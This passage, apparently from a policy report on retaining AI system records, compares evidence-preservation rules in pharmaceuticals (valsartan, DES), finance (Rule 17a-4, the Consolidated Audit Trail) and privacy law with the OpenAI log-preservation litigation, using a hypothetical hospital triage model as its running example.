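Valsartan is a common drug for high blood pressure. In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied the active ingredient to other drug makers, changed its manufacturing process to reduce waste and improve yield. PharmTech (2018) reports that the company submitted the change to regulators, who did not object. According to BioPharma Dive, American regulators later found that the company had not evaluated how the change might affect quality.

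The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) explains how NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans, is likely to have formed in valsartan. One step in making the drug uses azide, a reactive chemical, and the company destroyed the leftover azide with nitrous acid. A solvent called DMF can break down when hot into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrous acid to form NDMA. The agency says that nobody expected NDMA and that the company's routine tests did not detect it.

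On 6 June 2018, more than six years after the change, a customer complained about an unknown peak on the chart from a test for leftover solvents, according to a warning letter from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The peak was NDMA. PharmTech found that some press reports credited Zhejiang Huahai with noticing it first, while others credited Sandoz, the generic drugs arm of Novartis.

The company said that NDMA was difficult to detect. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA replied that the company's own charts might have contained signs of it, if anyone had investigated further. A hospital that kept only the triage system's rankings, and not the scores behind them, would similarly be unable to re-examine old results to answer a new question.

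Laboratories probably tested retained samples too. The European agency based its cancer risk estimate on average NDMA levels in the ingredient made since 2012. Routine tests in those years had not measured NDMA, so the older figures must have come from stored material or extrapolation. The US rule alone would not have guaranteed that the older material still existed, because by June 2018 a company selling tablets with a two-year shelf life could have discarded every sample made before June 2015.

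Companies do not always keep the samples they should. The FDA's *Retention Samples* page, which covers laboratories that compare drugs for manufacturers seeking approval, lists missing samples among the agency's most common inspection findings. In an unrelated case, a firm planned to test two-year-old samples, and the FDA asked in a warning letter where it would get them.

Batch records linked the ingredient to the medicines that contained it. European control laboratories compared NDMA levels in the ingredient and the finished medicines, and found that the medicines usually contained less, with differences ranging from 51 percent less to 10 percent more. Records also let companies identify which lots to recall. Mylan, whose valsartan contained a related impurity, recalled every lot it had distributed in the United States between March 2017 and November 2018, according to Managed Healthcare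 Executive.

Tracing was weaker inside the factory. RAPS reported that European inspectors found deficiencies in how Zhejiang Huahai tracked reprocessed or blended material. After blending, one batch number can cover several production runs. The European review also found that recycled solvents could carry the impurities from one production line to another, so a drug could be contaminated even if its own process could not produce NDMA. A triage model trained on another model's answers could acquire a fault in a similar way, and its own training records would not show where the fault began.

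Zhejiang Huahai's investigation concluded that only one of its valsartan processes was affected. The FDA challenged this conclusion with its own analyses of the ingredient and of finished drugs. It had physical samples to test, so it did not have to rely on the company's account.

### From a contaminated batch to one patient's cancer

A sample can show how much NDMA a batch contained, but not which patients' cancers the NDMA caused. The European Medicines Agency's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* put the lifetime risk at about one extra cancer for every 5,000 adults who took the highest dose of affected valsartan daily from July 2012 to July 2018. Roughly two in five people in Western countries get cancer at some point, so about 2,000 of those 5,000 would have had it anyway. The extra case would be about 0.05 percent of the total, and examining the tumours would not reveal which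 one the drug caused.

The share can be larger for a particular cancer. Gomm and colleagues (2021), in *N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and the Risk of Cancer*, followed about 780,000 German patients through health insurance data. They found no increase in cancer overall, but liver cancer was 16 percent more common among those who had received potentially contaminated products. Even if NDMA caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 14 percent of the liver cancers in that group, far below the 50 percent that a civil court generally looks for. The insurance data also show which product a patient received but not how much NDMA her tablets contained, so some patients counted as exposed may have taken clean ones.

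### DES: a known cause and an unknown maker

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. British researchers first made it in 1938 and never patented it, so any company could produce it. From the 1940s American doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriage. A trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

The daughters from these pregnancies usually seemed healthy. Then, in the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw a cluster of young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared eight patients, born between 1946 and 1951, with 32 women of the same age born in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, while none of the other 32 mothers had.

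In November 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing DES to pregnant women. Later research put the risk of the cancer at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. Many more had fertility problems or complications in their own pregnancies.

Eight patients were enough to link the drug to the cancer because the cancer almost never occurred in young women who had not been exposed to the drug. The triage researchers cannot rely on so few cases, because kidney failure has many ordinary causes.

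The daughters struggled to find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists often filled a prescription with whichever brand they had in stock. Two decades later, many pharmacies and doctors had discarded their records, some of the companies had closed, and few mothers could remember which pill they had taken. Today's US batch rule would not have preserved the evidence. Under that rule, a company that made a batch in 1950 with a three-year shelf life could have discarded the records in 1954, when a daughter born in 1951 was three. Even if kept, those records would have identified only the manufacturer's customer, usually a wholesaler or pharmacy, and not the patient.

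### How Sindell divided the damages

Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, sued several drug companies but could not say which one had made the pills. She could point to an older California case in which two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction and the injured man could not tell whose shot had hit him. The court held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court declined to apply that rule as it stood because, with so many makers, the company responsible might not be among those sued.

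The court created a new rule by four votes to three. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES used to prevent miscarriage, each company pays a share of her damages equal to its share of the market. A company owes nothing if it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

Suppose a daughter's damages are 1 million dollars and she sues four companies.

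| Company | Market share | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 |
| D | 10% | $100,000 |
| Companies not in court | 10% | Nothing |

She receives 900,000 dollars. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court confirmed that the remaining companies do not have to pay the missing tenth.

The result is almost certainly wrong for her, since one company probably made all the pills, but over many cases each company pays about the right total. If 1,000 daughters each have damages of 1 million dollars, company A's pills harmed about 400 of them, so with perfect records it would owe about 400 million dollars. Under *Sindell* it pays 400,000 dollars to each of the 1,000, which is the same total.

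The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it had nothing to do with, without proof that it was probably responsible. A daughter who knows which company made the pills can also end up worse off than one who doesn't, because she can collect only from that company and gets nothing if it is bankrupt, while the other can collect from several solvent companies. The market shares also depend on sales records that may be as incomplete as the pharmacies' records.

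The highest courts of Missouri, Iowa, Illinois, Rhode Island and Ohio declined to adopt market-share liability in DES cases. In *Smith v. Eli Lilly* (1990), the Illinois court doubted that anyone could establish reliable market shares. In *Mulcahy v. Eli Lilly* (1986), the Iowa court thought the legislature should decide on such a change.

Some courts went further than California's. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court divided liability by national market share and held a company liable even if it could prove that it had not made the plaintiff's pills. This rule is simpler to apply, but it removes one reason to keep records, because a company can't use them to get out of the case. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a DES daughter could claim her full damages from any one of the makers, unless that company proved that its product had not harmed her. That precedent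 may matter more than *Sindell* for an EU patient.

New York's legislature also reopened expired DES claims for one year in 1986. A legislature could do the same for people harmed by AI, but it couldn't restore logs that had been deleted.

### Weights as a retained sample

Unlike retained tablets, preserved model weights do not decay if someone maintains the copies, and testing does not use them up. As with valsartan, investigators can apply a test that nobody had thought of when the product was on sale. In September 2018, European laboratories published methods for finding NDMA, which they could use on any older material that still existed.

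The comparison with retained samples is limited because a tablet contains the same amount of NDMA in any laboratory, while a model's rankings also depend on the prompt, the retrieved documents and the rest of the replay package. The rule that a sample must stay in its marketed container addresses a milder version of this problem. For an AI system, the equivalent of the container would include the hospital's threshold, which the provider may never have had.

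The retention period would also have to be counted differently, because software has no expiry date and one release can stay in use for years. The European drug-safety rule, which requires records to be kept while the product is authorised and for ten years afterwards, suits software better than the American batch rule. If the ten years ran from the triage system's last use, they would end in 2040, the same year as under Boeing's rule for production records. A patient who sued in 2041 would be too late to ask for the weights.

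### Market shares when models differ in risk

Most triage patients would not need to rely on *Sindell*, because their hospital would know whose system it had used. But suppose the triage provider sent each request to one of three companies' base models, A, B or C, and kept no record of which. Bills show how many patients each model ranked, but nobody can tell which model ranked a particular patient. Of 100,000 kidney patients, 100 developed kidney failure because of a low ranking, and each suffered damages of 1 million euros.

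| Base model | Patients ranked | Failures caused per 10,000 | Failures caused | Pays by market share | Pays by share and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 2 | 10 | €50 million | €10 million |
| B | 30,000 | 4 | 12 | €30 million | €12 million |
| C | 20,000 | 39 | 78 | €20 million | €78 million |

Under plain market shares, the developer of the safest model pays five times the value of the harm its model caused patients, while the developer of C pays about a quarter of the harm its model caused. Developers also have less incentive to make their models safer. If C's developer had halved its model's risk, it would have prevented 39 injuries and 39 million euros of harm but saved only 7.8 million euros itself, because most of the savings would have gone to the other two companies.

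Dividing liability by market share works for DES because every company used the same formula. Courts have disagreed about whether to do this when products differ. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to do it for lead paint, partly because the pigments were not equally toxic. In *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed it for a blood-clotting product that had infected patients with HIV, although not every batch was contaminated.

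The last column of the table weights each company's market share, *s*, by its model's risk, *r*:

company's portion = *s*·*r* ÷ (sum of *s*·*r* for all the companies)

An AI court might be able to improve its figures this way if the developers had kept their weights, though a DES court could not have. Investigators could run all three models on the same patients' details, with the rest of the 2029 system unchanged, and count how often each wrongly ranked a kidney patient as low. If a wrong ranking does the same damage whichever model produced it, they would need only the ratio between the models' error rates, not the true rate of kidney failure for each model.

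The method fails for any developer that has deleted its model. A court could assign that developer the highest error rate found among the others, or an even higher one, which would give every developer a reason to keep its weights. But a court might hesitate to penalise a lawful deletion, just as it might under the Product Liability Directive.

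## Finance: fixed terms and tamper-evident storage

US stockbrokers must hand over their records whenever the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks for them, even if nobody has lost money or filed a lawsuit. The SEC can penalise a firm that lacks the records. A health regulator with the same power over hospitals could check in 2030 whether they were keeping their triage logs, ten years before any patient had a reason to sue.

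### What Rule 17a-4 requires

The main American rule covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The retention periods below were in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, ledgers and customers' accounts | Six years |
| Order tickets, bank statements, contracts and business messages | Three years |
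| Terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | Three years after the firm stops using the manual |
| Founding documents and minute books | As long as the firm or a successor exists |

Investment advisers are under a different rule and must keep messages for five years, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

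The rule for manuals would suit the settings of a hospital's triage system. The hospital would keep the old threshold of 0.70 and every later one until three years after it stopped using the system.

Another provision covers the reports that firms run to spot unusual activity in customers' accounts. Firms must keep these reports for 18 months unless they can reproduce them on request. A firm that has changed its computer system so much that it can't reproduce an old report must instead supply the parameters it used at the time. A hospital under a similar rule could replace its triage software but would have to keep a record of the threshold the old software used.

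### Storage that prevents or reveals changes

Broker-dealers that store these records electronically can choose between two methods. The older one is write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase during the retention period. The SEC added the other in November 2022, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2022). It allows changes if the system logs every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the name of the person responsible. The log must also make it possible to recreate the original. The SEC added this option to take account of two decades of advances in record-keeping technology, according to its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025).

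If a hospital manager tried in 2031 to change a threshold in the 2029 log from 0.70 to 0.60, write-once storage would prevent the change. The audit-trail alternative would allow it, but an investigator could see both numbers, the manager's name and the date. As with hashes, neither method would reveal an entry that was false from the start.

Whichever method the firm chooses, it needs a backup or an equivalent safeguard. Its system must automatically check that it is storing records completely and accurately, and must be able to supply copies that people can read and copies that computers can process.

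### Access, and firms that close

A broker-dealer must be ready to produce any stored record immediately for the SEC, state regulators and the industry bodies that supervise it. By comparison, the Post Office typically waited two to six weeks for older Horizon data. A senior manager at the broker-dealer or an outside party must also sign a promise to retrieve the records if the firm fails to.

A broker-dealer must keep its records even if it stops trading or gives up its registration. An outside company that stores the records must acknowledge in writing that they belong to the broker-dealer. Cloud companies that use a newer form of this acknowledgment also promise not to obstruct a trustee liquidating the firm. A similar promise from the triage provider's cloud company could save the logs if the provider went bankrupt, as long as someone kept paying for the storage.

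SIFMA, a trade body for securities firms, wants the SEC to stop requiring these third-party promises. According to InvestmentNews, SIFMA argues that they discourage the use of cloud storage and that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" relied on one to obtain documents. But rare use is weak evidence against a safeguard meant for failed firms, since most firms stay in business.

### Longer periods in Europe

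The European Union's main law for investment firms, MiFID II, requires them to keep recorded calls and electronic messages about orders for five years, or up to seven if the national regulator asks. Customers can request the records that concern them. A companion regulation requires firms to keep data on orders and transactions for five years.

The technical standards for trading algorithms are closer to what AI investigators need. A firm must record each material change to its trading software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Its reports to regulators also contain a code for the person or algorithm that made each investment decision. With equivalent records, the triage investigators could learn who had raised the threshold and which release had ranked each patient. Under the AI Act, financial institutions must keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law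 already requires.

### Following an order from firm to firm

A share order can pass through several firms before anyone trades, and each firm sees only its own part. American regulators used to piece together an order's history from separate systems, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). One of those systems, which is still in use, holds only completed trades, so it would not show an order that someone placed to mislead other traders and then cancelled.

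In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and the industry's own regulator to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024. It covers shares and listed options, and records each order's origin, its movements between firms, any change or cancellation, and any trade that results.

Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm reports the order under its own identifier. The central database links A's identifier to B's and B's to the exchange's, then gives the chain a single number. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and correct any errors by the third day. Regulators can see the corrected chain by the sixth day.

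Because both the sender and the receiver report an order, a missing report can show up as a broken link within days. If hospitals and AI providers had to report each triage request in the same way, a regulator would notice in 2029 that a provider had stopped logging. Mahale's specification also calls for a shared identifier, but without a central check, a gap might go unnoticed until 2040.

The chain also depends on accurate clocks. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and to keep logs of the checks for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Triage would not need such precision, but the clocks would still have to roughly agree. If a provider replaced a document at 14:00 and the system ranked a patient at 14:01, a two-minute difference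 between the provider's clock and the hospital's would leave investigators unsure which document the model had read.

### What CAT costs, and who pays

The SEC estimated in 2016 that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was first set at over $248 million and later cut to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget is about one dollar per million events, excluding what firms spend on their own reporting.

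Some of the savings come from keeping less data. Since 2026 the exchanges have been allowed to delete all CAT data after three years and some options quotes after six months. An AI archive could face similar pressure to delete records, because storage must be paid for every year while the records may not prove useful for decades.

The industry has also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which divides the cost of each transaction equally among three parties, including the exchange and the buyer's broker.

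### Customers' names

CAT's original design included customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC began to drop such details in 2020, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges remove the remaining names, addresses and birth years, including those already stored.

Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into a code. A separate, secure part of CAT then converts that code into a second one, which regulators use in place of a name. To get the name, they have to ask the broker.

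The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), argued that collecting personal details in the system violated Americans' constitutional right to privacy. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the group cited a leak of SEC case files, which the agency's inspector general was investigating, as proof that personal data remained at risk.

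Regulators now get customers' names through the older system for completed trades, so removing them from CAT did not end the risk of exposing them. One industry group told the SEC that a single response from that system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Even so, a health regulator could use codes like CAT's to count kidney failures for each release of a triage system, and ask hospitals for names only when it needed to warn people.

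An investor who sues her broker can't get records from CAT, because the rules reserve its data for regulators. An AI archive with the same restriction would help a regulator find a dangerous release but leave an injured patient to prove her case from whatever the hospital and provider had kept.

CAT's future is unsettled. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system and fund it with money from Congress, while firms would keep reporting substantially the same information (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

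### Penalties without proof of harm

Staff at many financial firms discussed business in text messages on their own phones, so their employers had no copies. The SEC's cases over these "off-channel" messages led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to SIFMA figures reported in FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The SEC did not have to show that any investor had lost money. SIFMA complains that the agency held firms strictly liable, regardless of their good-faith efforts to comply.

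For latent harm, this kind of enforcement has a great advantage over lawsuits. In the earlier example, a company expected to save 170,000 euros by deleting its records. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a regulator will ask for them while the company still has to keep them. Any fine above

170,000 ÷ 0.2 = 850,000 euros

would make deletion the more expensive choice. The fine would arrive within a few years, so the company could not discount it as heavily as a claim in 2041, and the regulator would not need to know what the missing records contained.

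SIFMA's objection still has some merit. A hospital that faced heavy fines for every missing message might keep everything, including private conversations of no use to an investigator. SIFMA asks for a clearer list of the messages that count and for safe harbours, which would protect firms that meet set conditions. Both could work for AI if the conditions included regular checks that the logs were complete.

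The SEC has changed its approach since Paul Atkins became chairman in 2025. In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), ICI, an investment fund trade body, praises him for refocusing enforcement on harm to investors and calls the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate". Atkins has told a congressional committee that the SEC is reviewing what it expects firms to record, according to Reed Smith's *SEC signals modernization of off-channel communications, e-delivery rules*.

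Concentrating on proven harm may be a sensible use of a financial regulator's staff. An AI regulator that did the same would lose most of the advantage, because in the triage case it would not ask for the logs until evidence of injury appeared in 2040.

### AI prompts and bank models

Rule 17a-4 covers messages that a firm sends or receives, including internal ones, if they relate to its "business as such". It does not mention AI, but an email to a customer about that business is a record even if software wrote it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

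It is less clear whether a firm must keep the prompt behind the email, because a question typed into an AI assistant may not count as a message. If the firm keeps only the email, an investigator can read the bad advice but can't tell whether the broker asked for it or the software added it. The SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the words "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Firms could avoid this uncertainty by storing each prompt with the message it produced.

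Bank supervisors have concentrated on making sure banks can explain their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to document each model well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail, and to keep an inventory that included recently retired models. A bank could follow this advice and still be unable to run an old model. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, which fits an AI system that scores loan applicants better than one that drafts letters.

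### Why finance's periods are too short

Keeping records for three to seven years is enough for most audits and for disputes over trades, because customers receive statements and can see their losses. A patient with early kidney disease gets no such statement. If finance's periods applied to her visit of 1 June 2029, the record could be deleted in June 2032 under a three-year rule, in June 2035 under a six-year rule, or in June 2036 under a seven-year rule, four years before the researchers published. If the hospital stopped using the system at the end of 2030, even the more generous rule for manuals would require the threshold history to be kept only until the end of 2033.

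Some financial harms also take years to notice. Someone who takes bad pension advice at 40 may not realize it was bad until she retires, long after her adviser could have deleted the messages.

Finance is therefore a better guide to how an AI regulator could check records than to how long companies should keep them. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have better models for retention periods, particularly the rules that start the period when a product goes out of use and the rule that blood records be kept for 30 years.

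| Record | What starts and ends the period | Who can obtain it | If it is missing | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: cockpit sound | A loop of 25 hours on new aircraft, unless someone stops the recorder | Accident investigators, then the aircraft's operator | Investigators must rely on other evidence | Full execution record, saved after an alarm |
| Aviation: aircraft status | Runs while the aircraft is in service and passes to each buyer | The next owner and regulators | The aircraft may lose its certificate to fly | History of versions and settings |
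| Pharmaceuticals: US reserve sample | Ends one year after the drug's expiry date | The maker and the FDA | Nobody can test that batch for a new hazard | Weights, with the software and settings |
| Pharmaceuticals: EU blood traceability | 30 years, from distribution under the new regulation | Blood services, or whoever takes over their data | Nobody can link donor to recipient | Exposure record |
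| Finance: US brokers' messages | Three years | Regulators on demand; opponents through a lawsuit | Penalties without proof of harm | Prompts, answers and staff overrides |
| Finance: CAT | Exchanges may delete data after three years | Regulators only | Regulators must piece the order together from firms' records | Visit numbers and release codes shared between companies |

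## Privacy and duties to delete

The American exchanges could delete customers' names from the Consolidated Audit Trail because regulators can follow a trade without them. Sensitive details are harder to remove from a triage log. The entry for the visit of 1 June 2029 contains the patient's age and blood results, and may also contain a nurse's note that she had been drinking or was afraid to go home. It may also include the provider's system prompt, which competitors would like to read. Investigators in 2040 would want all of this, because the remark about drinking, for example, might have lowered her score.

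Ezell and colleagues note that AI incident databases are voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Investigators therefore depend on records that companies hold privately, and European privacy law limits how long companies may keep them.

### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Under its storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. The law does not set a fixed period. Article 17 also lets people demand that an organisation erase their data, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it.

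The hospital can refuse to delete the data if another law obliges it to keep them. The AI Act requires it to keep triage logs for at least six months. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, says this minimum gives companies a clear justification for their retention schedules, though it does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. National rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep the ranking itself for longer. Once the minimum period ends, the hospital needs another reason to keep the rest of the log.

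Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure if it needs the data "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The text leaves unclear whether this covers claims that nobody has made yet.

On a broad reading, the exception for legal claims covers all of these records, because a provider that patients can sue until January 2053 must be able to defend itself until then and cannot know in 2029 which visits they will sue over. The argument for a narrow reading is that almost any record might matter in some future lawsuit, so a broad exception would leave almost nothing to delete. In the earlier example, 4,960 of the 5,000 kidney patients never developed kidney failure, and most other emergency patients have even less reason to sue. A middle reading is easier to defend than either. Under it, the hospital may keep what a foreseeable kind of claim would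 require, for as long as someone could bring that claim, and must delete the rest. A retention period set by statute, like the 30 years for blood records, would avoid most of the argument, because the hospital could then rely on a legal duty instead of a possible claim.

Article 18 lets a patient stop a deletion by asking the hospital to keep data that it no longer needs but she needs for a claim. In 2029, however, she does not yet know that she needs the data, so she has no reason to ask.

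### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The most extensive public dispute over these questions is a group of American copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers and a class of authors have cases in the same proceedings. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025 the news publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to make it preserve all its users' conversations. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order wholesale preservation. But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted, and by May she still had no clear answer. Wang's *Order* (2025)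 of 13 May directed the company to keep and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider. OpenAI had argued that it still held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. She was not convinced that the deleted conversations were like the retained ones, because a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence.

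Invented figures show how much that could matter. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and ChatGPT copies an article in one in a million of the chats that remain but in ten in a million of the deleted ones. The true rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per million

A sample of the surviving chats would show a rate of 1, about half the truth.

Two users tried to intervene, and Wang rejected both requests. She rejected the first because the user was acting for a company, which needed a lawyer. The second user, Aidan Hunt, said he sometimes sent ChatGPT highly sensitive information and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program", according to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot. OpenAI told the public that it had to keep users' content indefinitely. The publishers replied that Wang had made clear the order was limited in time and scope, MediaPost reported.

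On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The two sides later negotiated an end to OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The court approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, and the duty had ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already separated and continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. For privacy reasons, the agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone harmed by one of those conversations could therefore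 lose evidence that would have been kept if the conversation had come from the United States.

### Twenty million conversations

The parties then disputed access to the logs. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and the publishers agreed, according to National Law Review, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

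OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) argued that the full sample would expose highly personal conversations of people with no connection to the case. The company said the publishers had also turned down summary data on how people used ChatGPT. In a letter to the court, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. She found that chats that copied nothing were also relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. For a similar reason, researchers studying a latent harm need the records of patients who stayed well. OpenAI (2025) objected to Stein that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them, but he affirmed her ruling on 5 January 2026.

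Removing the personal details caused another dispute. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per affected log. At a hearing in January, she told the company the data were "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed. A hospital could make the same mistake by blacking out every date and blood result, which would protect patients but remove the data investigators need to replay a case.

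### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI had destroyed some of its training data before any of these lawsuits. Class Plaintiffs (2025), the authors suing the company, say that in the summer of 2022 it deleted everything it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate library, after consulting its lawyers. The deleted files included the training datasets Books1 and Books2. The plaintiffs learned of the deletion in March 2024.

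OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use". When the authors asked for details, it claimed that attorney-client privilege covered its reasons. Wang wrote that the company's position on this "has shifted several times", according to LegalReader. Hershberger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* that Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to disclose its in-house communications about the deletion. In late December, the authors were still asking the district judge to leave that order in place, Law360 reported.

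These messages contain legal advice from 2022 that could help show whether OpenAI already expected to be sued when it deleted the data, about a year before the first copyright suit. Under Rule 37(e), it had a duty to preserve the data only if it expected a suit.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, held in collections of 78 million and 10 million. She also found that the company's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, was not properly prepared for questioning, and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

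Monaco's second round of questioning, in April, led to a much broader request. In a motion of 9 July, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. In May 2025 Monaco had sworn that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that OpenAI had already run such searches under the name Project Giraffe, and that it had 78 million conversations with personal details removed. Much of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how far it supports the publishers' claims.

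The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions of others, which made them unsearchable. They say that more than a million chats chosen for the 20 million sample disappeared while the preservation order was in force, and that OpenAI substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 chats after what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that these changes left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched their articles from the web.

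The news outlets want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their work. OpenAI replied in August that the outlets were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

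| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's witness was not properly prepared | Wang's finding, March 2026 |
| The first redacted sample was unusable | Wang's remark at a hearing, January 2026 |
| OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 | OpenAI acknowledges this; the reasons are in dispute |
| OpenAI let logs disappear despite the order of May 2025 | Allegation; in February 2026 Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue" |
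| OpenAI concealed its search tools | Allegation, which OpenAI rejects |
| Complete logs would have shown widespread copying | Allegation that the publishers want the court to adopt as a finding |

The sample has since become central to the case. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial in September, saying it had found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats. If the publishers win their motion, OpenAI can't use that count. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on sanctions. The lawsuits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a writers' organisation.

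### How long AI services keep conversations

Most conversations are never subject to a court order, so the provider's ordinary policy determines how long they are kept. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the company's retention periods.

| Service | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
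| ChatGPT for large organisations and universities | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days |
| Programming interface, which other companies build on | Inputs and outputs for 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| Programming interface with a zero-retention contract | No inputs or outputs |

All but the last have exceptions for legal duties. Anthropic's default in 2025 was also 30 days. If the triage provider had bought access to its base model on the standard terms, the developer would have deleted its copy of the 1 June visit by early July 2029. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer would never have kept a copy, so no court could order it to produce one. The provider and the hospital would have the only records.

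OpenAI also plans to let users encrypt their messages so that even the company can't read them. That would protect users from a careless or prying provider, but they would have to keep the key for as long as the evidence might matter.

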